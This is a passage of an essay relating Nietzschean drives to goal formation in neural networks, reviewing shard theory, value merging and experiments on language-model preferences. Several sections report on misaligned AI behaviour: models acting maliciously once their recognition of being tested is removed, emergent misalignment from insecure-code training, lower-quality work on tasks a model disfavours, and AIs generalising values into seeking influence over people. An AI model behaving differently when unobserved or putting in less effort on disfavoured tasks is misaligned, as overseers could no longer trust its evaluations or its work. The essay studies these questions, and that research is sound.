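Suppose each use of a heuristic adds 0.1 to its score. Sweeping then gains 0.058 per choice on average and each rival gains 0.021, so sweeping's lead grows by about 0.036. A bigger lead makes the robot sweep more often, which makes the lead grow faster. If each score grew by exactly its average amount, sweeping would go from 58% to 91% of choices in about 32 rounds. In the long run the robot will do only one job, almost certainly sweeping.

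However, plain policy-gradient methods, which are reinforcement learning methods that directly adjust how likely each action is, work differently. If the robot picks a heuristic that had probability *p* and receives reward *r*, training raises that heuristic's score by *αr*(1 − *p*), where *α* sets the step size. It lowers the score of every other heuristic by *αr* times that heuristic's own probability.

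Suppose every job earns a reward of 1 and *α* is 0.1. When the robot sweeps, the score for sweeping rises by 0.042, and when it does something else, that score falls by 0.058. Since it sweeps 58% of the time, the expected change is 0.58 × 0.042 − 0.42 × 0.058, which is zero. The expected changes in the other two scores are also zero. The robot succeeds at sweeping more often, but each success raises the score by less because the robot was already likely to sweep.

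Even when the expected change is zero, luck can move the scores a long way in any one run. But being ahead no longer helps a heuristic get further ahead, while earning more reward does. If mopping earned a reward of 2 and the other jobs still earned 1, the score for mopping would rise by about 0.017 per choice on average and the score for sweeping would fall by about 0.012, even though the robot started out sweeping far more often.

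The heuristics may also never compete. Suppose the crumbs are always in the kitchen, the toys in the nursery and the spills in the bathroom, and the network has separate scores for each room. The robot can sweep the kitchen a thousand times without becoming any less likely to put toys away in the nursery, so all three heuristics persist. But real networks use many of the same parameters in every room, so training in one room can change what the robot does in another.

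Even if sweeping did take over, it would replace the robot's other jobs rather than rule them. A robot that only sweeps is like the woman who has lost every drive except the drive to collect stamps. To rule, sweeping would have to direct the other jobs, for example by making the robot put away toys that are covering crumbs. The robot would need to work out that one job helps with another, and none of the calculations above lets it do that.

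### From many heuristics to one goal

Thane Ruthenis's *Value Formation* (2022) adds planning, accepting much of shard theory but expecting the shards to merge. Ruthenis imagines an agent whose heuristics together earn at least half of the available reward, in a world too varied for fixed responses to do much better. Training therefore gives the agent what he calls general-purpose search, a procedure that takes a description of a desired state and looks for actions that would bring it about. He then asks which state the agent will use this search to pursue.

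Ruthenis rejects the idea that a network's heuristics would become the single goal of pursuing whatever training rewards, for two reasons. The agent may have no concept of what training rewards, just as people in the Stone Age had no concept of genes. Its heuristics also contain much know-how that it can't put into words, and it would lose this if the search simply replaced them. Training makes small changes that improve performance immediately, so it is unlikely to make a change that first makes the agent much worse.

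Ruthenis thinks the agent gets to a single goal more gradually:

1. The heuristics set problems for the search. Where the robot once made a fixed movement at the sight of crumbs, it now looks for a way to get rid of them. Heuristics can also rule out some plans in advance or override the plan that the search finds, as when someone jumps back from a threat before thinking.
2. The agent uses the search to study its own heuristics. They have no common format, so it has to infer what each one is for from what it does. It can also imagine situations and see what it would be inclined to do in them.
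3. The agent looks for a further goal behind the goals it has inferred. If sweeping, tidying and mopping all help to keep the floor clear, it may conclude that a clear floor is the point of all three and pursue that directly.
4. If two goals have nothing in common, the agent keeps both. If they conflict, it weighs them by the strength of the heuristics behind them, and it may suppress a goal that always loses.
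5. The agent repeats this with the new goals until it has only a few left, or perhaps one.

Once the robot reaches the third step, it no longer cares about toys as such. It might throw them away, or lock the nursery so that the children can't drop any more. Ruthenis's own example is a man who grew up rich and loved expensive cars and silk pillows. The man decides that he really values status, and would then happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

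The outcome can depend on the order in which the agent combines its goals. Suppose a woman lives where there are few spiders and enjoys reading about them, so she concludes that she likes spiders. Then she moves to a country full of them and finds that they terrify her. She may decide that she likes spiders from a distance, or she may suppress her fear because it conflicts with her existing opinion. If she had met live spiders from the beginning, she might simply have thought them interesting but unpleasant.

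The process may also stop early, because some heuristics affect how the agent thinks about its own goals and can block a merger. Ruthenis uses this to explain why some people keep to a moral rule even when it makes their decisions less consistent.

It isn't clear which heuristics should count as signs of a goal. Ruthenis concludes that a person's way of folding a blanket does show that she values folded blankets, though so weakly that it will hardly affect the result. Katsafanas would say that a habit of folding blankets is no more a drive than a habit of scratching one's head. The answer matters because an agent that mistakes its skills for values will look for a purpose behind habits that have none of their own.

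### Turner's objections

In the first step, the search is like the intellect in *Daybreak* 109, which is the blind instrument of whichever drive is using it. In the later steps, the agent uses the search to decide what becomes of the heuristics that had been directing it. Turner objects to this reversal in a comment on Ruthenis's essay. He suspects that general-purpose search develops out of heuristics that control planning, and he doesn't see why they would lose control of it. On his view, the more general shards would keep directing the search, including any search into the agent's own mind.

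Turner also distrusts arguments about what training would favour unless they describe, step by step, what happens inside the network. Ruthenis answers that he did try to reason in small steps, and he gives a better argument in reply to another commenter. Someone who has lived in only one society can make people happy by following its norms, so he has no reason to ask what they are for. If he kept moving between societies with different norms, he would do better to realise that norms are there to make people happy, and then learn what does so in each place. This makes it plausible that varied training encourages broader goals. But Turner points out that ordinary motives such as going home or making people happy already apply in many environments, so an agent might cope with variety by having several broad goals.

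Their sharpest disagreement is about an AI with a shard that values people. Ruthenis fears that the AI would come to see humanity as one instance of something more abstract and give it up as easily as the vain man gave up his cars. Turner asks why the shard would support a plan in which people die. Ruthenis replies that the shard wouldn't, but that the AI might overrule it, like someone who hears a rustle in a forest she knows has no predators, feels alarmed, and ignores the feeling.

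The comparison doesn't help Ruthenis much. The woman still wants to be safe, and she ignores her alarm because she knows it is mistaken. An AI that cares about people would be right to expect the plan to kill them. To dismiss its concern as she dismisses her alarm, it would already have to regard people as a means to something else, which is what Ruthenis needs to explain.

Another commenter asks why an agent's existing goals wouldn't lead it to resist a merger that would leave those goals unfulfilled. Ruthenis agrees that this can happen, but he thinks many goals are too short-sighted to cause such resistance. An impulse to escape danger, for example, doesn't make anyone worry about her moral philosophy. Still, he concedes that merging could stop at almost any point, depending on how strong the tendency to merge is compared with the heuristics.

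### Whether incoherent preferences invite exploitation

Ruthenis's first reason for expecting goals to merge is that an agent with many of them would be "dutch-booked all the time". A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The usual example with preferences is a man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. If he will pay a penny for each swap, a trader can exchange his cocoa for coffee, then the coffee for tea, then the tea for cocoa. The man then has his cocoa back but is three pennies poorer, and the trader can start again.

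A robot's heuristics could conflict. Suppose one makes it carry toys from the nursery to the kitchen, and another makes it carry them back. It would go back and forth until its battery ran out. The argument is that training or the agent's own reflection will remove such waste, until the agent acts as though it were maximizing a single quantity, its utility.

The standard reply is that avoiding this kind of loss takes much less than a single goal. The man loses money only if somebody offers him the exchanges in the right order and he doesn't notice. He could remember that he started with cocoa and refuse to pay for it again. Training also penalizes only the losses that occur during training. Most importantly, an agent can have consistent preferences about many different things. A robot that always values one toy put away as much as three crumbs swept up has two aims, but it will never accept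 a series of exchanges that returns it to where it started at a loss.

Turner makes a similar point in his comment. He describes utility as a measure for trade-offs, such as between chances to eat ice cream and chances to make diamonds, and denies that it is a target the agent pursues everywhere. Ruthenis accepts that these two goals wouldn't merge and that the agent would maximize a weighted sum of them. Such a sum is closer to the contract in *The Gay Science* 333 than to the rule of one drive. The exploitability argument gives some reason to expect that the robot's two ways of moving toys will come to agree, but not that one will direct the other.

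### Values that become special cases

In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo gives a different reason to expect values to merge. An agent systematizes its values when it comes to represent them as special cases of a simpler and broader value. He compares this to Newton's mechanics becoming a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts with much the same moral intuitions as other people and ends up caring mainly about welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions.

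Ngo thinks the result depends on a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, which he uses to mean preserving the values and goals one already has. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and developers often encourage this with weight decay, a method that keeps shrinking the parameters during training. Other features of training are conservative, since each step changes the network only slightly and the earlier layers can be harder to change than the later ones.

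Ngo worries about what a broader value might leave out. An AI that had learned to value emotional connections with people, or appearing trustworthy, might systematize that value into a goal of gaining influence over people. The same process could also go well if an AI that valued obedience and human morality came to value doing what people would have wanted in some idealized setting.

But Ngo calls his account very speculative, and he gives a reason to think AIs will systematize less than people do. He thinks human brains face tighter limits on size and data than artificial networks do, so people have more need to economize. Even people are selective, systematizing their moral views but seldom their taste in food. Training can also make a value narrower, which Ngo calls concretization. If an AI values acquiring resources and is then trained where money is the only resource, it may end up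 valuing only money.

Ruthenis, commenting on Ngo's essay, says that his earlier model was basically the same and that he no longer thinks it is needed. He asks why an agent that values three things would rewrite itself to value a fourth that happens to explain them. He now thinks that people find it convenient to reason at a more abstract level. Someone who loves Alice and Bob may work to improve the economy for their sake and, over the years, forget that they were the reason she cared about it, though an ideal agent would not forget.

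Ngo replies that the old values often leave it unclear what to do. A person who is against lying may not know what counts as a lie, or what to do when honesty conflicts with kindness, and a broader value can settle such questions. This is an advantage, but there are other ways to get it. Another commenter suggests that a person could add exceptions as she meets hard cases, as expert chess players do with the rules they learned as beginners. An agent would have a reason to prefer the single value only if it cared about simplicity for its own sake or was short of room for exceptions. Ngo expects AIs to have more room for exceptions than people do.

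### Absorbing a heuristic and blocking it

When the robot decides that a clear floor is the point of all its work, it still puts toys away, so its tidying seems to have been sublimated. On Creasy's account, however, a sublimated drive has to keep its own aim, and the agent that Ruthenis describes stops caring about its original goals once it has merged them. Ngo gives the example of a person who valued honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian and starts to lie whenever lying is useful. On Creasy's account, this person has lost the old value and kept only a useful skill. Gemes could still call the change sublimation, because he lets a sublimated drive exchange its aim for another.

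We could test the robot by hiding some toys in a cupboard it knows about, where they're off the floor but not in their proper place. If putting toys away is still one of its aims, it will move them to where they belong. If its only aim is to keep the floor clear, it will leave them in the cupboard.

Ruthenis gives one example that meets Creasy's stricter standard. A man wants to smoke, but his concern for his health always stops him. He works out that he wanted to smoke partly to relax and partly to feel cool, and finds that carrying a stylish fidget toy does both. The two wishes keep their own aims and now have a regular outlet that doesn't harm his health.

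Before he found the toy, his desire to smoke was repressed, because he still had it but his concern for his health kept him from acting on it. A heuristic that stops an agent from even considering certain plans may similarly repress other heuristics. Ngo warns that negotiations between shards could leave some of them with almost no power, which would also be repression if those shards could still affect what the agent does. Removing a heuristic altogether would be elimination, and Ngo suggests that concretization might do this by pruning circuits the network no longer uses.

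A repressed drive leaves a person more and more frustrated, but if a network's parameters no longer change, blocking one of its heuristics doesn't make that heuristic stronger. Suppose the robot learned early on to shove furniture aside when it cleans, and later learned not to do so when people are in the room. If the first heuristic is still there, the robot may shove the furniture whenever the house is empty, but it would push no harder after a year with people around than after a day.

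## What experiments show about goals in trained networks

Researchers can run a network thousands of times from the same starting point, read every number inside it, and change one of those numbers to see what happens. They can't do this with a person. These methods ought to help us tell whether a network's heuristics are separate, whether one of them blocks the others, or whether one goal organizes the rest. Most experiments so far have measured how consistently a network chooses, which is easier.

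### Cheese or the corner

One small network shows separate heuristics quite clearly. In every maze it trained on, the cheese was near the top right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined about 5,000 mazes in which the network comes to a fork, with the cheese one way and the corner the other. The network reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be wrong 29% of the time. They reduced the error to 18% by basing predictions on three distances: from the corner to the cheese, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese in steps. The straight-line distance helped predict the network's choice even after they controlled for the number of steps,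 although walls can make it a poor guide to how far the network has to travel. Nearby cheese attracts the network, much as a juice pouch within reach attracts the baby in Turner and Pope's example.

The researchers then looked for numbers inside the network that track the cheese's position. Halfway through the network are 128 grids of numbers, called channels, and in eleven of them high values mark where the cheese is. When the researchers replaced the values in these eleven channels with values from a maze with cheese in another place, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. With values from a maze with cheese in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, though this worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving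 the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers missed.

These results support the view that the network has separate heuristics. It doesn't go to the corner to get cheese, or pick up cheese to reach the corner. The distances largely decide which tendency wins, and the corner seems to keep attracting the network even when an edit draws it elsewhere. However, the network has only 3.5 million parameters and no way of examining what its two goals have in common. The results show that training can leave two goals unmerged, but not that a network able to study its own heuristics would keep them separate.

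### Rankings without cycles

A large language model is a network that has learned to continue text, and that developers then train further to answer as a helpful assistant. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 such models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." They then tried to fit a utility to each outcome. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so they treated each utility as a bell curve with a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*². The probability that the model chooses outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

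Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model chooses outcome 1 about 84% of the time.

If a model chose at random between each pair of outcomes, a quarter of all sets of three would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. These models also followed their own rankings fairly well when they answered freely. On questions such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, they named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues checked GPT-4o and its smaller version most closely, and found that their rankings stayed much the same in seven languages and when the questions contained typing errors. Some of the rankings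 were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones.

This is good evidence that the choices are orderly, but consistent preferences don't require a single goal. The models' rankings may come from many unrelated sources. Larger models ranked outcomes more like one another, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because the models learned from much of the same text, which many people wrote for many purposes.

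The method also hides one kind of disorder. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always picked the first option would therefore look indifferent between the two, even though it had a strong habit unrelated to either.

Their experiment on means and ends comes closer to testing for a ruling goal. They wrote 20 scenarios in which one of two starting points leads, with some probability, to a good or a bad result. If working hard gives a 70% chance of promotion and taking it easy gives 20%, a model that cares only about the promotion should value the two starting points in proportion to those chances. Larger models followed this pattern more closely, and it disappeared when the researchers made the chances unrealistic. So the models seem to value some things as means. But the researchers fitted the values of the ends separately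 for each scenario, so the experiment doesn't show that the ends in the 20 scenarios serve any further end.

### Asking in a different way

Other studies have found that the rankings depend a lot on how the questions are asked. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether models hold the values of particular cultures. The models' preferences were highly unstable when the question format changed, and their answers on some issues poorly predicted their answers on others.

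In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models perform the tasks they chose. They use "preference" to mean only a stable disposition to choose, and make no claim about feelings. In several models, the position of an option strongly affected the choice, so they estimated this effect and removed it. The remaining preferences were still orderly. As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A).

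The models' preferences were also fairly similar. They liked explaining concepts and disliked recommending products, judging moral questions and answering obscene ones. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. They chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. They most liked questions that invite the kind of writing models produce when they can write anything, which Wang and colleagues call leisure. The researchers generated these questions with a language model and took the others from Quora. Since the models also preferred well-written questions, their preference for leisure may partly reflect the quality of the writing.

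A tendency to keep conversations pleasant might explain why models avoid both obscenity and unwelcome truths, but not why they dislike alphabetizing. The preferences look more like the result of several lasting tendencies than of one, and the experiment doesn't show that any of these tendencies directs the others.

Asking models for amounts of money raises a further problem. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a traveller's wishes and asked what the traveller would pay for various flights and rooms. A model that answers $300 for one flight and $250 for another should also say that the traveller would be indifferent between them if the first cost $50 more than the second. Ford and colleagues found large and persistent disagreements between answers to these two types of question, so no single utility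 function fitted them. But the models were estimating someone else's preferences, so this is more a warning about the method than evidence about the models' own goals.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict what the models would do in the last round of a game, when there is nothing left to plan for. In every game, every model took more for itself than predicted. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) likewise found that preferences inferred from choices whose results were uncertain described later actions substantially better than stated preferences did. These results fit well with Richardson's distinction between the values people put into words and the values built into their bodies, since a model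 can have a consistent set of stated values that doesn't govern what it does.

### Preferences and effort

A ruling drive should affect how a person does other things. For example, we would expect a scholar to write a chapter better when it matters to her. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether the outcomes a model ranks highly affect its work in this way.

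Seven models first chose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another, and utilities fitted to some of these choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the rest. Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. It was told that if its piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Other models compared the pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for.

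The pieces written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is no better than chance given the margin of error. The models could write better than this. When Zhou and Ackerman stressed how important it was to do well, the resulting pieces won 76.8% of the time. Even when they only called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", its pieces won 61.2% of the time.

A promise of funding may have no effect on a model that has no evidence the promise is real, but harmful outcomes did have an effect. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the pieces won only 40.5% of comparisons with pieces written for no stated outcome, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. A tendency to avoid harm seems to have made the writing worse. This is inhibition, which is part of Riccardi's definition of dominance, but it isn't organization, because the tendency gave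 the writing no new purpose.

Writing quality may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a task in which models work toward a donation, and how long they persist depends on who will receive the money. A preference may therefore affect how long a model keeps trying even if it does not affect its prose. Together, the two studies suggest that a model's preferences influence some of its behaviour but leave much of it unaffected.

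### Random and systematic errors

Even a network with one goal might pursue it badly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' errors are systematic, as they would be if the models steadily pursued the wrong goal, or random. They used a standard way of dividing up error:

error = bias² + variance.

To illustrate the formula, suppose a thermostat should keep a room at 20 degrees, but the room is at 22 half the time and 24 the other half. The average is 23, so the bias is 3. The variance is 1, and the average squared error is 3² + 1 = 10. If the room were instead at 17 half the time and 23 the other half, the bias would be 0 and the variance 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 10% in the first case and 100% in the second.

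The researchers usually ran each question at least 30 times, using models that included Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. Some questions tested scientific or general knowledge, some asked the model to repair software, and some were about the risks of AI. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors became. This also held among answers to the same question, so it was not only because hard questions take longer. Answers with longer reasoning had a larger random share of error, although they were right about as often.

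The size of the model had mixed effects. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were less random on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of various sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, their bias (consistent error) shrank faster than their variance (random error), apparently because they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

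Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. The evidence supports the likeness to accidents better than the claim about goals. Their measure covers one question at a time, so it can't show whether a model pursues the same goal in different situations. A network that always followed a separate rule for each maze would make no random errors and could have any number of goals. A sniper with one enemy and shaking hands has a single goal, but his shots vary widely. Likewise, the networks in the bowl experiment had one objective, and their errors still became mostly random.

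The measure also needs a correct answer to compare with, so Hägele and colleagues could not fully apply it to open-ended goals. They believe that none of their tasks significantly rewarded the wrong thing, and they worry that systematic errors would dominate if training did so. All the models they tested date from 2025, and stronger ones may correct more of their own mistakes. Averaging many answers to the same question reduced the variance as theory predicts, but an AI can't average over repeated attempts at an irreversible action, such as deleting a file.

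### One scale for opposite characters

A language model can play characters who want opposite things. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) investigated what happens inside the network when it does this. They had two models choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000 and fitted a utility to each task. Then they searched for a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, called a direction, that would predict these utilities.

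The direction they found predicted preferences among new tasks, with correlations of about 0.87 and 0.94 in the two models. In one of them, Google's Gemma-3-27B, they could also use it to control which task the model chose. They pushed the model's activity along this direction while it read one task and the opposite way while it read the other. The chance that the model chose the first task went from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which task they favoured. Pushing in a random direction had no effect.

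Gilg and colleagues found the direction using only the choices Gemma made as a helpful assistant, the character it plays by default. When they told Gemma to be evil, harmful tasks scored higher than harmless ones along the same direction. The direction predicted the evil character's preferences rather weakly, with a correlation of 0.24, but the assistant's own preferences were slightly negatively correlated with them. In open-ended conversation, pushing the model along the direction seemed to make the evil character more evil and a contrarian character more contrarian.

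The direction therefore seems to work as a scale on which the current character weighs its options. Unlike a drive, this scale can favour any kind of activity. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of an underlying preference that stayed the same across characters. This is some evidence against a single hidden goal, but not strong evidence, because a hidden goal might not affect choices between ordinary tasks.

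A character is a better candidate for a ruling tendency than the scale is, because it changes many choices at once and puts the same skills to different uses. But one sentence in the prompt can install it and another can replace it, whereas a drive lasts. Training can produce a more lasting change. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Researchers at OpenAI later traced much of this effect to internal features that resemble a malicious character, and reduced the bad behaviour by weakening those features.

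This is the best evidence so far that one trait can reorganize many behaviours. If the training had only strengthened many unrelated bad habits, weakening a few features should not have reduced so many of them together. But a character is a way of behaving, and it need not include a goal. For example, someone can be nasty to everyone he meets without trying to achieve anything by it.

### Shared information and a shared goal

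One goal can probably organize a network's other tendencies only if they share some information. But they can share information without sharing a goal, just as drivers in a city can use the same traffic report to get to different places.

Some neuroscientists think the brain has a "global workspace", a shared store that many separate, specialized processes can all read. On this theory, a person becomes conscious of something when it enters the store. Anthropic's researchers argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have developed something with a similar function. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to output that word now or later. Together these patterns make up what they call the J-space.

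The J-space contains words that the model uses but does not output. When the researchers told Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, "halfway" and "done" were active there, although neither was in the prompt or the answer. When they suppressed the J-space, a model could still produce fluent text but had trouble with more complex reasoning. Many parts of the network read from the J-space and write to it, but most of what the network represents lies outside it. This is a little like Nietzsche's view that conscious thinking is the small part of our thinking that takes place in words.

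The parts of a network that use the J-space need not serve one goal. A cleaning robot's sweeping and tidying heuristics could both read "kitchen" from a shared store and still compete over what to do there. A shared store would make it easier for one tendency to direct another, because the first could write something that the second reads. The experiments show that the store exists, but not that any one tendency controls what goes into it.

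Two of the findings bear on how tendencies are related. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active in the J-space, as if the model had recognized that it was in a test. When the researchers removed these patterns, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had not shown before. This resembles repression, since the tendency was present and something that depended on recognizing the test held it back. The model could also have separate heuristics, one for stories and another for what it takes to be real life.

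For the other finding, the researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the implanted patterns largely undid the improvement. The principles the model would state on reflection had affected its behaviour, as Katsafanas thinks happens in people. To meet his condition for unity, the model would also have to stand by its action after learning what had moved it to act.

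If training doesn't produce a ruling drive, a designer could try to build one in. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes a component that determines whether an AI continues, stops or changes course, while a language model works out how to carry that out. The language model would have the role that the intellect has in *Daybreak* 109.

So far Shkolnikov has tested only a simulated bacterium with a controller of 20 parameters. Controllers that stay near food last longer and so leave more mutated copies of themselves. In one simulated world, they stayed near it by pushing steadily backwards, which he had not expected. When he reversed a sensor in another world, populations that could still mutate learned to find the food again in all three runs. The experiment shows that selection can produce useful behaviour in a controller with no stated goal. He has not yet connected such a controller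 to a language model, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could rule the model's other tendencies.

### What consistent choices leave open

A ranking shows which option wins, but not what happens to the losing tendency. Two models might both have a tendency to be frank and a stronger tendency to please. If a man asks them what is wrong with his novel, and they are allowed to choose another question instead, both always do.

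In the first model, the tendency to please has repressed the frankness, which never gets an outlet. In the second, that tendency has sublimated the frankness, so the model is blunt where bluntness is welcome, such as when a programmer asks it to find her mistakes. If we only offer the models a choice between the novel and some easier question, they will give the same answers. Their rankings will have no cycles, and the same utilities will fit both.

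We would learn more by following Mollison's advice to look at what they do. We could require both models to discuss the novel. The first would probably flatter the author. The second might be both frank and pleasing by listing the faults as ways to improve the next draft. We could also tell the models that nobody will ever read their answers. The first might then suddenly become frank, while the second model's frankness would change less.

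Tests like these have to put pressure on a model by changing its situation, because a blocked heuristic doesn't get stronger over time. If the model recognizes that it is being tested, it may behave differently.

Researchers can avoid some of this trouble by working on internal features. They could look for the patterns behind the tendency to please, weaken them, and see what happens to the frankness:

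- If the two tendencies are separate, the model should be about as frank as before, and on the same occasions.
- If the tendency to please was blocking the frankness, the model should become frank where it used to flatter or keep quiet.
- If the tendency to please was organizing the frankness, the model should lose its sense of when to be frank. It might be rude to the novelist and no longer bother to find the programmer's mistakes.

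The results would still need careful interpretation. A network can have several mechanisms for the same goal, as the maze network did for cheese, so if nothing changes, the researchers may have weakened only one of them. A pattern may also stand for different things when the model plays different characters, as Gilg and colleagues found, so the researchers would have to check it in each. Any large change might damage the network, so they should also check that an equally large change in a random direction doesn't have the same effect.
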